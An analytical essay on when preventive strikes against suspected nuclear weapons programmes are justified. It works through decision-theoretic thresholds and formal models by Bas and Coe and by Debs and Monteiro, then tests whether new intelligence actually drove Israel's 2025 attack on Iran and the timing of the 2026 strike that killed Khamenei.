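If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 25 percent if a miss is three times as bad as a mistake, and rises to 75 percent if the reverse is true. So two allies with these opposite views can read the same reports, agree that the chance of a programme is 60 percent, and still disagree about whether to attack. Sharing more intelligence would settle the disagreement only if it moved their shared estimate below 25 percent or above 75 percent.

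A justified strike also causes harm, including retaliation and deaths, so C_missed is the harm the strike would prevent minus the harm it would cause. Suppose a strike causes 1 unit of harm whatever it hits and an enemy bomb would cause 4. If the strike is sure to work, C_missed is 3 and the threshold is 25 percent. If it would work only half the time, it prevents 2 units of harm on average, so C_missed falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. A government considering an attack on a plant deep inside a mountain therefore needs stronger evidence than one considering an attack on an exposed building in a desert, even if the two programmes are equally dangerous.

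A government can apply this rule correctly and still make many mistakes. When its belief is only just above 25 percent, nearly three in four of the strikes it orders will hit a country with no programme. It accepts that error rate because it considers a miss much worse. The people living near the target may disagree, and an attacker that leaves their losses out of C_false will set its threshold too low from anyone else's point of view.

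The belief *b* also has to be about the source of the danger. At al-Kibar the danger came from a weapons programme, so the threshold applied to the belief that Syria had one, however sure American agencies were that the building was a reactor.

### What waiting costs

Governments can usually put off the decision. Suppose that a conclusive check is under way, and let *x* be the chance that the opportunity to strike disappears before the result arrives. If there is no programme, waiting costs nothing. If there is one, waiting costs C_missed with probability *x*. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *b* × *x* × C_missed, and waiting is better than striking now unless

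*x* > (1 − *b*) × C_false / (*b* × C_missed).

| Belief that the programme exists | Largest acceptable risk of losing the opportunity, if the errors cost the same | The same, if a miss costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 22% |
| 75% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 11% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% |

Under the first rule, a government with a belief of 60 percent that considers a mistake and a miss equally bad should strike, because 60 percent is above the 50 percent threshold. If a conclusive check is possible, the same government should wait for it unless the chance of losing the opportunity to strike is more than about 67 percent. If it considers a mistake three times as bad as a miss, it should wait whatever that chance is, because the formula puts the threshold for striking above 100 percent.

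These limits translate into deadlines. If the chance of losing the opportunity is 10 percent a month, the cumulative chance is 19 percent after two months, 27 percent after three, 65 percent after ten and 69 percent after eleven. At a belief of 60 percent, the ally that fears a miss three times as much as a mistake can wait up to two months for a check, and an ally that fears both errors equally can wait up to ten.

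The table also shows how harmful overconfidence can be. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is. He expects this error mostly where the officials who run diplomacy don't help make the estimates, and where the leader has no combat experience. If a leader puts the probability at 90 percent when the evidence supports only 60, the acceptable risk of waiting, at equal costs, falls from 67 percent to 11. The leader will then see an emergency even though the evidence would have allowed months of checking.

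Checks are rarely conclusive in practice. Suppose a government thinks a programme is 60 percent likely to be real, and that striking a programme that doesn't exist and leaving a real one alone would each cause a loss of 1 unit. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance of losing the opportunity to strike while the check runs. If the check misses 30 percent of real programmes, a government that waits will leave a real programme alone 51 percent of the time: 30 percent because the opportunity is lost, and 21 percent because the check misses it. The expected loss is about 0.31 from waiting and 0.40 from striking now, so waiting is better. If the check misses 60 percent of real programmes, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 0.43, and striking now becomes slightly better.

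### Bas and Coe: when silence raises suspicion

So far the government's belief has changed only when a check produced a result. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state whose belief changes even when it learns nothing new. Coe's doctoral dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), contains an earlier version that explains the set-up at length. State A has nuclear weapons and state B wants them. Each period goes as follows.

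1. A either attacks B or offers it a share of whatever the two countries are disputing. War ends the dispute for good but costs both sides.
2. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to work on a bomb. If B refuses, there is war.
3. B has to clear two technical hurdles, for example making the bomb material and then building a device. Each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, so neither side can predict the date.
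4. At the start of the next period, A may receive accurate information about the stage that B has reached. Otherwise it hears nothing about it. If B has obtained the bomb, A finds out immediately, for example because B tests it.

A also receives signals about whether B is working on a bomb, but it can ignore them if the two have no agreement. In that case B always works on one, because A would have to offer a nuclear-armed B a larger share. A knows this and is uncertain only about B's progress.

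The model depends on what A would do if it knew that B was on the last stage. Let *S* be the fall in A's chance of winning a war once B has the bomb, *K* the two sides' combined cost of war in each period, and *w* the share of the disputed stakes that A expects from a war now, after subtracting its own costs. Let λ be B's chance of clearing the second hurdle in a given period and δ the weight that A gives to the next period compared with this one. Rearranged, the condition that Bas and Coe prove in their online appendix is that A attacks if

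[δλ / (1 − δ)] × (*S* − *K*) > 1 − *w*.

The left side is A's long-run loss from letting B finish, minus the costs of war that A would avoid. The right side is the most A could gain from one more period of peace, since at best B would concede everything in dispute. With δ at 0.95, λ at 0.3, *K* at 0.10 and *w* at 0.85, A attacks if the bomb would cut its chance of winning by 30 percentage points (1.14 is more than 0.15), but tolerates the programme if the bomb would cut it by only 12 points (0.11 is less than 0.15).

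If A would tolerate B's programme at its last stage, it would tolerate it at any earlier stage, and no discovery would lead it to attack. B would make concessions now to keep A from attacking, but it cannot concede more than everything in dispute, and it cannot credibly promise not to use the bomb's bargaining power later. If the bomb would shift power far enough, no offer B can make is large enough to prevent war.

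If A would attack a programme on the last stage, it attacks either when it learns that B has reached the second stage or after a certain number of periods in a row without any information. A report that B is still on the first stage resets the count to zero.

The second trigger works because B is likely to keep making progress while A hears nothing. Imagine 100 programmes that each have a 30 percent chance a year of clearing the first hurdle and a 10 percent chance of clearing the second. In the first year, 30 of them clear the first hurdle, and 3 of those also clear the second and build a bomb, which A sees. Of the 97 programmes without a bomb, 27 are now on the second stage, so A's suspicion after one silent year should be 28 percent. Suspicion keeps rising after that, but more slowly, as the first row shows.

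| Chance of clearing the second hurdle each year | 1 silent year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 47% | 60% | 70% | 77% | 100% |
| 50% | 18% | 27% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 43% |

In the second row the last hurdle is easy, so a programme that reached it would probably have produced a bomb by now. The absence of a bomb therefore suggests that B is stuck on the first stage, and A's suspicion never rises above 43 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent and no prospect of a check, A would strike after the third silent year in the first case and never in the second, even though it has received no new evidence in either.

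A strike that follows a long period without new intelligence can hit a programme that was still in its first stage. Coe calls this a "mistaken" war. A was right that B wanted the bomb but had no way of knowing that B had made so little progress, so its decision was rational even though A might regret it.

Coe matches the model's outcomes to real cases, with mixed success. The Soviet Union fits the path where a programme succeeds earlier than its rival expects. Iraq in the 1990s fits the path of recurring crises, each ending when inspectors found that little work had been done. He suggests an Egyptian attack on Israel in the 1960s as an example of war after a long silence, but Israel struck first in 1967. He puts Osirak and al-Kibar on the path where A learns that B has reached the second stage and attacks. Osirak is an awkward example because Iraq had bought the reactor openly. Bas and Coe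 also class both programmes as still in the first stage in their later appendix, because neither country had finished its reactor.

In the model, better monitoring reduces mistaken wars, but it can also help B get the bomb. Suppose that B has a 30 percent chance of completing each stage in a year, and that A's yearly chance of learning B's stage rises from 10 to 50 percent. If A strikes after a single year without learning B's stage, B's chance of getting the bomb rises from about 10 percent to about 14, because the extra information often shows that B is still on the first stage, which gives B another year to work. If A never strikes without proof, B's chance falls from about 81 percent to about 46, because A is more likely to detect B on the second stage. These figures assume that A's patience stays the same as its monitoring improves, though in the full model A usually waits longer. According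 to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe conclude that governments must judge each policy by its likely effect on each potential proliferator.

### Debs and Monteiro: when the programme itself is in doubt

A government often does not know whether another state has a weapons programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models this problem. One state decides whether to arm, and a rival sees only imperfect signals of that decision before choosing between making an offer and starting a preventive war. In the fuller version of the model, in the technical appendix, a preventive war stops the first state from arming for only a limited number of periods.

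If the stronger state could see perfectly whether the weaker state had decided to arm, there would be peace. The weaker state would not try to arm, because the stronger state would attack before the weapons were ready. If the weaker state might be able to arm unseen, it is tempted to finish the weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. The stronger state knows this, so an absence of evidence no longer reassures it, and it may attack without conclusive proof.

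Some of those attacks will hit a state that was not arming. The American judgement in 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme was this kind of mistake, because Iraq had no active programme. In Bas and Coe's model, the mistake is instead about how far an existing programme has progressed. Someone hearing a claim of new evidence should ask whether it bears on the existence of a programme or on its progress.

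The result also implies that a state with nothing to hide should benefit from being open. This works only if the rival believes what it sees, and in 2003 the United States did not believe what it saw in Iraq.

Negotiation is another option, though it may depend on the threat of force. In a follow-up paper, Bas and Coe argue that the two sides can reach a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a costly conflict. They expect deals either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes it is close to success. Sanctions enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. A late deal also has to be more generous, which makes it harder to settle early because a state that expects a better offer later has a reason to continue its programme.

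### Short programmes leave less time

The length of a secret weapons programme affects both the chance of finding it before it is complete and the time left before completion once it is found. Suppose outsiders discover such programmes at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, or an average of one discovery for every five years of exposure. If a programme takes *T* years to complete, the chance of finding it before then is 1 − e^(−0.2*T*).

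| Length of programme | Found before completion | Found with at least six months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 2 years | 33% | 26% |
| 3 years | 45% | 39% |
| 6 years | 70% | 67% |

Outsiders would have to discover one-year programmes six times as fast to find 70 percent of them. Even then, many discoveries would come too late for a careful check. They would leave six months at most, and the verification and debate that Washington went through in 2007 would use up much of that time.

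An intelligence service's discovery rate is unlikely to be constant, because buying equipment, digging foundations and connecting a water supply create signs at different times, and a builder can hide some of them. No one has a good estimate of the average rate either, since programmes that were never discovered are missing from the record. Coe assumed in his simulations a 10 to 50 percent chance per period of learning a programme's stage, with periods of three months to a year. He chose that range because it seemed plausible to him, and he was modelling a programme that the rival was already watching.

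Bas and Coe find that a fast programme is often not B's safest way to a bomb if A knows how fast it is. A small gain in speed helps B. A larger one usually makes A strike early enough to reduce B's overall chance of success, and also causes more mistaken wars. Speed is therefore mainly an advantage for programmes that nobody suspects or that rivals think are slow.

### What past cases can show

Bas and Coe tested their theory on 22 episodes in which a state pursued nuclear weapons, counting a restarted programme as a new episode. They split Iraq's work, for example, into three episodes, divided by the raid on Osirak in 1981 and the Gulf War in 1991. They identified attacks using Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's 2010 dataset, which covers 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. They added the American invasion of Iraq in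 2003 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. To gauge what rivals believed, they relied mainly on American intelligence estimates that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compiled in a 2014 study of how the United States misjudged foreign nuclear programmes.

The paper counts a programme as "nearing success" once the low end of the estimated time to a bomb is four years or less. It concludes that a programme's progress and rivals' estimates of that progress explain how most of these confrontations developed and ended, which it presents as a challenge to earlier studies.

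The test is useful but has serious weaknesses, most of which Bas and Coe acknowledge. They had no estimates from any potential attacker except the United States, so they often used American figures for what Israel or another rival believed. The entries for Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2003 and 2005, which record attacks that the United States or Israel considered, are tentative because governments have not declassified the documents. Bas and Coe also left out the American and British attacks on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they judged to be punishment, and an attack on India that Pakistan considered in 1984, which they judged to be retaliation. They report that the results hold without several of their more doubtful choices, but with 22 episodes a few decisions could still affect the results a lot.

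A bigger difficulty is that three of the best-known attacks hit programmes that, on their coding, no rival thought were nearing success. These are Israel's strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar and Iraq's strikes on the Iranian reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. They appear to contradict the prediction that a rival waits until a bomb seems close. The probable explanation for the two Israeli strikes is that Israel timed them by the months left until the reactor started up, whereas the measure is based on the years left until a bomb. Israel did not want to bomb a running reactor, so it expected to lose its opportunity long before Iraq or Syria could have had a weapon. In the waiting rule, *x* was therefore high even though the bomb was years away.

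The data also do not separate what rivals had just learned from what the programme had just done. Bas and Coe record the year rivals began to watch a programme closely, which is not necessarily the year they discovered it. They usually use the year of the first American estimate, or of the first serious discussion of an attack if that came earlier. When they use the discussion to date the start of monitoring, that date cannot show whether new evidence prompted the discussion. They date American monitoring of Egypt from 1963, before Egypt had a programme. For Syria they chose 2005, when American intelligence had located the site, rather than 2007, when photographs identified the reactor.

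The estimates cause a similar problem, because a discovery can change them while the programme stays the same. Bas and Coe assume that the Soviet Union thought South Africa was nearing success after 1976, partly because the Soviets had detected the test site in the Kalahari. They therefore record a discovery as a judgement about progress. By 2001 the United States had concluded that North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons some years before. The estimate went straight from a bomb being far off to North Korea already having one, so the episode from 1995 to 2006 has no year in which the United States thought a bomb was near. In 2003 and 2004 the United States and Israel apparently thought Iran was within four years of a bomb, but in 2005 the United States changed its estimate to 2010 at the earliest.

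Bas and Coe cite Montgomery and Mount's finding that the United States generally watches the programmes of friendlier states less closely. A late first estimate may therefore mean that a programme was well hidden, or only that the United States was not watching it closely.

Past strikes provide some indirect evidence about how often discovery matters. According to a summary of Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have carried out more than ten strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targets were nominally peaceful facilities under IAEA safeguards. Outsiders already knew those facilities existed, so their discovery cannot have prompted the attacks, although new evidence about their purpose could have.

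A direct test would need separate dates for each programme's start, its main milestones, when a rival obtained the evidence that changed its mind, and when the rival considered or launched an attack. It would also need to include discoveries that led to no attack, such as Kumchang-ri, where American inspectors found empty tunnels. The dates would have to be more precise than the year, because al-Kibar's identification, its last visible construction and the raid all happened in 2007.

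## Checking a claim that new evidence forced a strike: Iran in 2025

Enough dates are public to check what Israel had learned by the time it decided to attack Iran in June 2025. The bombing began on 13 June. Israel hit the enrichment plant at Natanz and Iran's missile sites, and killed senior commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 21 June the United States joined the war and bombed Natanz, the mountain plant at Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The war lasted twelve days. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, justified Israel's attack partly by citing new intelligence that Iran had begun turning its enriched uranium into weapons.

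### What Israel said it had learned

Israel made its case in public statements, a dossier for allied governments and anonymous briefings to journalists. The most specific claims were the hardest for outsiders to check.

In a statement printed by Israel Hayom (2025) on the day of the attack, Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. He said that in recent months it had taken "steps that it has never taken before" to turn that uranium into weapons, and that it could have a bomb within a few months or a year. In *Information on the Iranian Nuclear Project* (2025), published the same day, the IDF described a secret plan to develop every component of a weapon and said that the work had recently sped up. An army spokesman called this "unequivocal proof" that Iran was working to acquire nuclear weapons in the near future, according to SpaceWar.

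The material the army published with its notice proved much less. It consisted of a graphic, a video about IAEA reports, and documents from an Iranian archive that Israel had exposed in 2018. The archive concerned AMAD, the weapons programme that Iran shut down in 2003. Those documents can show what Iran once knew how to do, but not what its scientists did in 2024.

The dossier for allies was more detailed. *The Economist* had not seen it, and its article *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* relies on one source's account. The dossier alleged that about six years earlier, scientists had formed a "Special Progress Group" under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the former head of AMAD, whom Israel assassinated in 2020. The group's alleged aim was to shorten the time Iran would need to build a bomb once the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, ordered one. Slides that Israel published on 13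 June covered this background. Israel told only the allies that the group had stepped up its research at the end of 2024, that scientists had hidden some nuclear material from the IAEA, and that they were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force. Israel argued that the commanders were being told the secret for the first time so that work on fitting a warhead to a missile could begin.

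Unnamed officials went further, according to NDTV. They claimed that Iran formed groups of scientists in late 2023 or early 2024, and that the Israeli army had concluded that Iran decided, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, to build a bomb. After the war, Iran International reported newly released details of a January 2025 warning from Israeli military intelligence about a coordinated project to complete the last stage needed for a nuclear missile.

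These accounts date the start of the work to about 2019, late 2023 and the turn of 2025. The dates can be reconciled if scientists formed a group, expanded it and then sped up. The accounts of what Iran was making are harder to reconcile. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, July 3, 2025* (2025) cites a New York Times report from February 2025 that a secret team might be looking for a faster way to build a simple bomb. A missile warhead has to be much smaller, and making one is a separate and difficult job. Iran could have been working on both, but each would need its own evidence. Even if the meeting with the missile commanders took place, it would have marked the start of work that The Economist thought could take Iran a long time.

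### Crude device or deliverable weapon

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, gave the Senate the intelligence agencies' joint view. Gabbard (2025), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. But she also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians had begun to discuss a bomb openly, which had probably emboldened those who wanted one.

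Days after the war began, Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN, in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*, that American agencies thought Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. As CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* points out, the estimates in circulation measured different things, so this one does not necessarily contradict Netanyahu's estimate of a few months. The table adds figures from Just Security's *Why War?*, an article sympathetic to Israel's reading, and from Michigan Public's *Israel and U.S. intelligence differ on status of Iran's nuclear program* (2025), which quotes the nuclear expert David Albright.

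| Who made the estimate | What Iran would have at the end | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (Just Security) | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Probably less than a week |
| Mossad (CSIS) | A crude device | 15 days |
| Albright (Michigan Public) | A rudimentary bomb | About six months |
| Netanyahu (Israel Hayom) | "A nuclear weapon" | A few months to a year |
| US intelligence (CSIS) | An assembled, deliverable weapon | At least three months |
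| US intelligence (Lillis and Cohen) | A weapon and the means to deliver it | Up to three years |

Netanyahu's estimate and those of the American agencies differ mostly because they measure different things. His range fits Albright's estimate for a rudimentary bomb, while the agencies' three years includes the time needed for a working delivery system. The two American figures are a minimum and a maximum, so they do not conflict, though they are of little use to a president for planning.

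Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the estimates. The Mossad and Albright both estimated the time to a simple device, but Albright's figure is about twelve times as long. American agencies estimated that enrichment alone would take one to two weeks. That would leave almost no time within the Mossad's 15 days to turn uranium gas into metal and shape it into a core, unless Iran had prepared everything else in advance. The secret group was allegedly doing that preparation, so the new evidence mattered most to the Mossad's estimate.

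Israel also had reason to worry about a bomb too crude to deliver by missile, because a single successful test might have deterred any later attack on Iran.

### How much did the missing order matter?

The Americans counted Iran as building a weapon only if Khamenei had ordered it. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, thought the order mattered little. According to Just Security, he told senators on 17 June that saying Iran was not building a weapon was like saying a football team that had advanced 99 yards did not intend to score.

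The comparison is strongest as a point about warning time. Suppose outsiders would need a month to notice that Khamenei had ordered a bomb. They would have five months left to respond if Iran needed six months from the order to finish a device, but if Iran needed only 15 days, they would find out after the bomb was complete. In that case, the fact that he had not yet given the order would give them no protection.

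The football comparison is weaker as an argument about intentions. Unlike a team that stops on the one-yard line, a government can gain a good deal by stopping just short of a bomb. It can use the option to build one as a bargaining tool and avoid some of the penalties for building it. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent since 2021, close to the 90 percent that counts as weapons-grade. In 2025, American agencies still saw no order to build a bomb.

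Ratcliffe's argument can also be made without the secret group, because it is based on Iran's uranium, which the IAEA had been measuring all along. By the agency's figures, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from about 275 kg in February 2025 to about 409 kg in May, or from roughly six bombs' worth to nine. This was serious progress, but a first bomb needs only one bomb's worth, so the argument would have supported a strike in February almost as well as in June.

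### What the IAEA could and could not see

On 12 June, the day before the attack, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in twenty years. The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to explain, not a current effort to make a bomb. On 17 June Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that it had no proof of a systematic effort to move to a nuclear weapon (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). The agency had taken the same position in May, according to PBS's *Strike on Iran*.

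The two statements are compatible because much of the unexplained work was old. For example, the agency's report of 31 May described Iran's plan in 2003 to test a simulated weapon without weapons-grade uranium. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike* notes that an earlier investigation had found no credible indications of weapons development after 2009.

Grossi's statement is weak evidence that Israel was wrong. Inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, and scientists can run computer models or test explosives without using any. Iran had also kept the agency from monitoring its production of centrifuges since early 2021, and the agency said it could no longer verify that the programme was entirely peaceful. Its failure to find evidence therefore proved little, as with the search for a Syrian reprocessing plant in 2007. The claim about hidden nuclear material was the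 part of Israel's dossier that inspectors were best placed to check, if they were told where to look.

### Did the evidence arrive before the decision?

Netanyahu said during the war that in November 2024 he had ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear programme (Ynetnews, *Netanyahu*). He first set the attack for the end of April 2025, a date that Al-Monitor (2025) also quotes. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet give the fullest account of the decisions behind these dates in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, based on their interviews with Israeli and American officials for the Washington Post.

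| When | What Israel or the United States learned | What Israel decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | Iran was doing new computer modelling and experiments | |
| Summer 2024 | Scientists were gathering to resume theoretical weapons research | |
| October 2024 | Iran had apparently resumed research on high explosives | Destroyed a suspected research building at Parchin and much of Iran's air defences |
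| November 2024 | | Netanyahu ordered preparations for an attack |
| January 2025 | Israeli military intelligence warned of a coordinated weapons project | |
| By March 2025 | | Senior officials had decided to strike by June, with or without the United States |
| April 2025 | | Put off the attack planned for the end of the month |
| Undated | Scientists were due to meet the missile commanders | |
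| Late May or early June 2025 | | Netanyahu chose the exact date |

Some of the evidence came before the November order. Both countries had known since at least the summer that scientists were returning to weapons research. The reports of faster work came too late to influence that order, because the group allegedly stepped up its research only at the end of the year.

Netanyahu's explanation of the order supports this reading. He said that Israel had just killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, and that the collapse of Iran's alliance would push Tehran to speed up its nuclear work. "That's exactly what happened," he added. By his account, he gave the order because of a forecast, which intelligence from the following months seemed to confirm. A government that has predicted a speed-up is likely to read ambiguous research as evidence of one. The Economist also mentions the risk of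 confirmation bias, though it adds that Israel's intelligence services had disagreed with Netanyahu about Iran before and supported him this time.

Shih and colleagues describe the autumn order to prepare as a general one and report a firmer decision to attack by March. The January warning could have influenced that decision, but the planned meeting with the missile commanders probably could not have, because Israel was still describing it as a future event when the war began in June.

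American intelligence provides an independent check on the dates. From late 2024, US agencies noticed Israel's preparations and warned Washington that Israel would probably attack in the first half of 2025. The forecast was correct, and the agencies could make it from Israel's behaviour without knowing what Iran's scientists would do next.

Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) takes the opposite view, calling intercepted proof of trigger components and successful weaponization experiments the "final straw" that made immediate action necessary. But it also reports that Netanyahu approved the plan in November and that Israel nearly attacked in April and again in May. If the proof arrived after those dates, it cannot explain why Israel was already about to attack, and if it arrived earlier, something else must explain the wait until June.

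The Parchin strike of October 2024 comes closer to an attack prompted by a discovery. According to CSIS, Israel destroyed the Taleghan 2 building after signs that Iran had resumed research on high explosives there or elsewhere. But Iran had fired missiles at Israel at the start of that month, and Israel was going to retaliate anyway. As with the soil sample from al-Shifa in 1998, the evidence probably explains the choice of target better than the timing.

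### Did others who saw it agree?

American officials reached part of Israel's conclusion before Israel did. Shih and colleagues report that in 2024 officials including William Burns, then the head of the CIA, reviewed new intelligence on Iran's scientists. They concluded that the scientists were exploring ways to build a crude bomb faster if Khamenei chose to have one. The director of national intelligence's July 2024 report to Congress omitted the usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

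Albright told The Economist that Western intelligence services generally accepted most of the claims in the dossier, and that American analysts agreed Iran had accelerated its preparations. The hidden material and the missile meeting were new to him. When Israel presented its intelligence again in 2025, American officials saw nothing startlingly new in it.

The services disagreed about whether the research meant that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but even there the difference was small. Israeli officials privately acknowledged that they, too, assessed that Khamenei had not ordered one. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, said there was never a "smoking gun" showing that the scientists had broken new ground on forbidden work such as multi-point detonation, which sets off explosives around a bomb's core at the same instant. But he thought that some of their topics were hard to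 justify as civilian, and that Khamenei probably knew about them. Because Nagel supported the war, his admission that proof was missing is more credible than it would be from a critic.

Accounts also differ on what the research involved. CSIS lists multi-point detonation tests among Iran's reported experiments, but a person briefed by Israeli officials told Shih and colleagues only that scientists were revisiting studies of a multi-point detonation device. The difference matters because a test requires hardware and people willing to use it, whereas revisiting a study may only mean that a scientist reread old files.

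American officials disagreed about how close Iran was to a weapon. According to Lillis and Cohen, Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, thought Iran could obtain a usable weapon sooner than the civilian agencies estimated. President Trump went further and said that Iran had been "very close" to a bomb. Then on 20 June Gabbard said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. Her emphasis had changed a few days after Trump publicly dismissed her March testimony, and The Cipher Brief presents this as a surprising turn towards Netanyahu's position. But both statements can be true, because in March she described what Iran was doing and in June she described what it could do if it chose.

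The Cipher Brief also argues that either American intelligence had failed badly or politicians had misused intelligence to justify a war they had already planned. The services agreed on most of the facts, however, so another possibility is that Israel was more afraid than the United States of failing to detect a bomb. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, said the real division was between the intelligence services and the politicians. The person briefed by Israeli officials took a similar view, believing that Netanyahu had greatly exaggerated the analysts' findings but not that the analysts had slanted their work.

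Agreement between allies who share intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems, because one bad report can mislead them all, as happened over Iraq in 2003. But in this case the American agencies accepted the reports about the scientists and still rejected the conclusion that Iran was building a bomb, so it is less likely that they were simply repeating what Israel had told them.

### What else explains the date?

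An attack on Iran also became less dangerous for Israel, and so more attractive, in the autumn of 2024. Hezbollah, which Israel had long expected to retaliate for any such attack, had lost its leader and many of its missiles since the summer. Israel's strikes in October had also destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

Israeli officials also wanted to strike by June because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year, one person told Shih and colleagues. Of all the reasons on record, this one comes closest to explaining the actual date, and it is unrelated to the scientists.

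Negotiations explain why Israel did not attack in April. Trump told Netanyahu that the United States would open direct talks with Iran. The Jerusalem Post cites a New York Times report that Trump had blocked a planned Israeli strike in favour of those talks. Netanyahu has said only that the April date did not work out "for various reasons", and Ynetnews called the reasons operational in its headline. The American account is more convincing, because several administration officials supported it and Netanyahu avoided denying that Trump had stopped him.

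By June the talks may have given Israel a reason to attack soon. The United States and Iran were about to meet for a sixth round when Israel struck. An Israeli official said there had been concern that any deal would still let Iran have a bomb eventually. Bombing Iran would also have been much harder once Trump had signed an agreement.

Smaller considerations also favoured striking soon. General Michael Kurilla, the head of Central Command, had helped Israel plan for war and was due to retire. The Mossad had smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, where the authorities might find them at any time. Israeli officials said that this risk partly influenced the choice of 13 June, but not the decision to attack, which Netanyahu had made months earlier.

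Israel was also worried about ordinary missiles. Netanyahu said that Iran was trying to produce 300 a month. Just Security reports that Israeli intelligence estimated the arsenal would grow from about 2,500 to 8,000 within two years, and that Iran had quickly repaired the factories Israel bombed in October. The missile buildup gave Israel another reason to act early that did not depend on the claims about weaponization.

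An Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that there had been no better time to strike, but that Israel had acted out of necessity, not merely because it had the opportunity. "What if they break out," he asked, "and there is no way for us to notice?" That fear is a serious reason to attack, and it also drives the attacks in Debs and Monteiro's model. But fear of missing future evidence is different from having just received new evidence, and it would have applied in 2024 as well.

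Even if Iran's scientists had done nothing new after the summer of 2024, an Israeli attack in the first half of 2025 would still have been likely. Israel would have had a weakened enemy, a plan and a force hidden inside Iran, and it would have expected Iran to restore its air defences by the autumn.

### Has anything since confirmed the claims?

At al-Kibar, the ruins supported the photographs within weeks, and inspectors found the fuel nineteen years later. No comparable confirmation followed the attack on Iran. Davenport wrote in the summer of 2025 that neither Israel nor the United States had presented intelligence suggesting that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The January warning became public only after the war. It came from the same Israeli services that had made the original claims, so it helps to date their beliefs but does not show that they were right.

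The attack made confirmation harder. It killed the people who knew most about the research, and Iran responded by passing a law that stopped cooperation with the IAEA. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence's research department, complained that Israel no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium or centrifuges were. Nagel argued that what Israel had known about the scientists was "not relevant anymore" after it had killed them, but that information still matters to anyone who has to judge a later claim that new evidence forced a strike.

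The most recent notable American assessment, given on 18 March 2026 during a second war with Iran, addresses a different question, whether Iran had been rebuilding its nuclear programme. Gabbard told the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026) that before the new war Iran had been trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear sites and had refused inspectors access to key facilities. According to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026), her written testimony said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. She left that sentence out when she spoke, and Roll Call (2026) considered the two versions contradictory. Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026) reports that she said at the same hearing that Iran had an "intention to rebuild".

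The statements may conflict less than they seem to, because a government can intend to rebuild without having started. They all concern what Iran did after June 2025, so they don't show whether a secret group was preparing a bomb before then.

### The 2026 war: intelligence that set the hour

The second war began on Saturday 28 February 2026 with a joint American and Israeli attack that killed Khamenei. This time new intelligence did affect the timing. The CIA had been tracking Khamenei for months when it learned that he would attend a meeting of senior officials in Tehran that Saturday morning. According to The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), the United States and Israel were already poised to attack and adjusted the timing partly because of this information. CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in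 Iran, source says* reports that the information accelerated the strike.

Landay, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report that their sources had expected Khamenei to hold the meeting on Saturday evening. Israeli intelligence then detected that it would take place in the morning, and the attackers moved the strikes forward. The accounts disagree over whether the CIA or Israel made the discovery, but they agree that it concerned where Khamenei would be at a certain hour. If the earlier plan was to strike during the evening meeting, the new information brought the war forward by less than a day.

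The opportunity was not unique either. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that their services had watched Khamenei and his closest advisers meet almost every week for much of the previous year. If the attackers had missed that Saturday's meeting, they might well have had another chance soon, although the start of a war would have sent the leaders into hiding.

Intelligence about a target can be tested almost immediately, as when the strike showed whether Khamenei was at the meeting. A claim about what a group of scientists intends may stay unresolved for decades. Successful targeting intelligence should therefore not make anyone more confident in claims about intent, even when the same agencies supply both.

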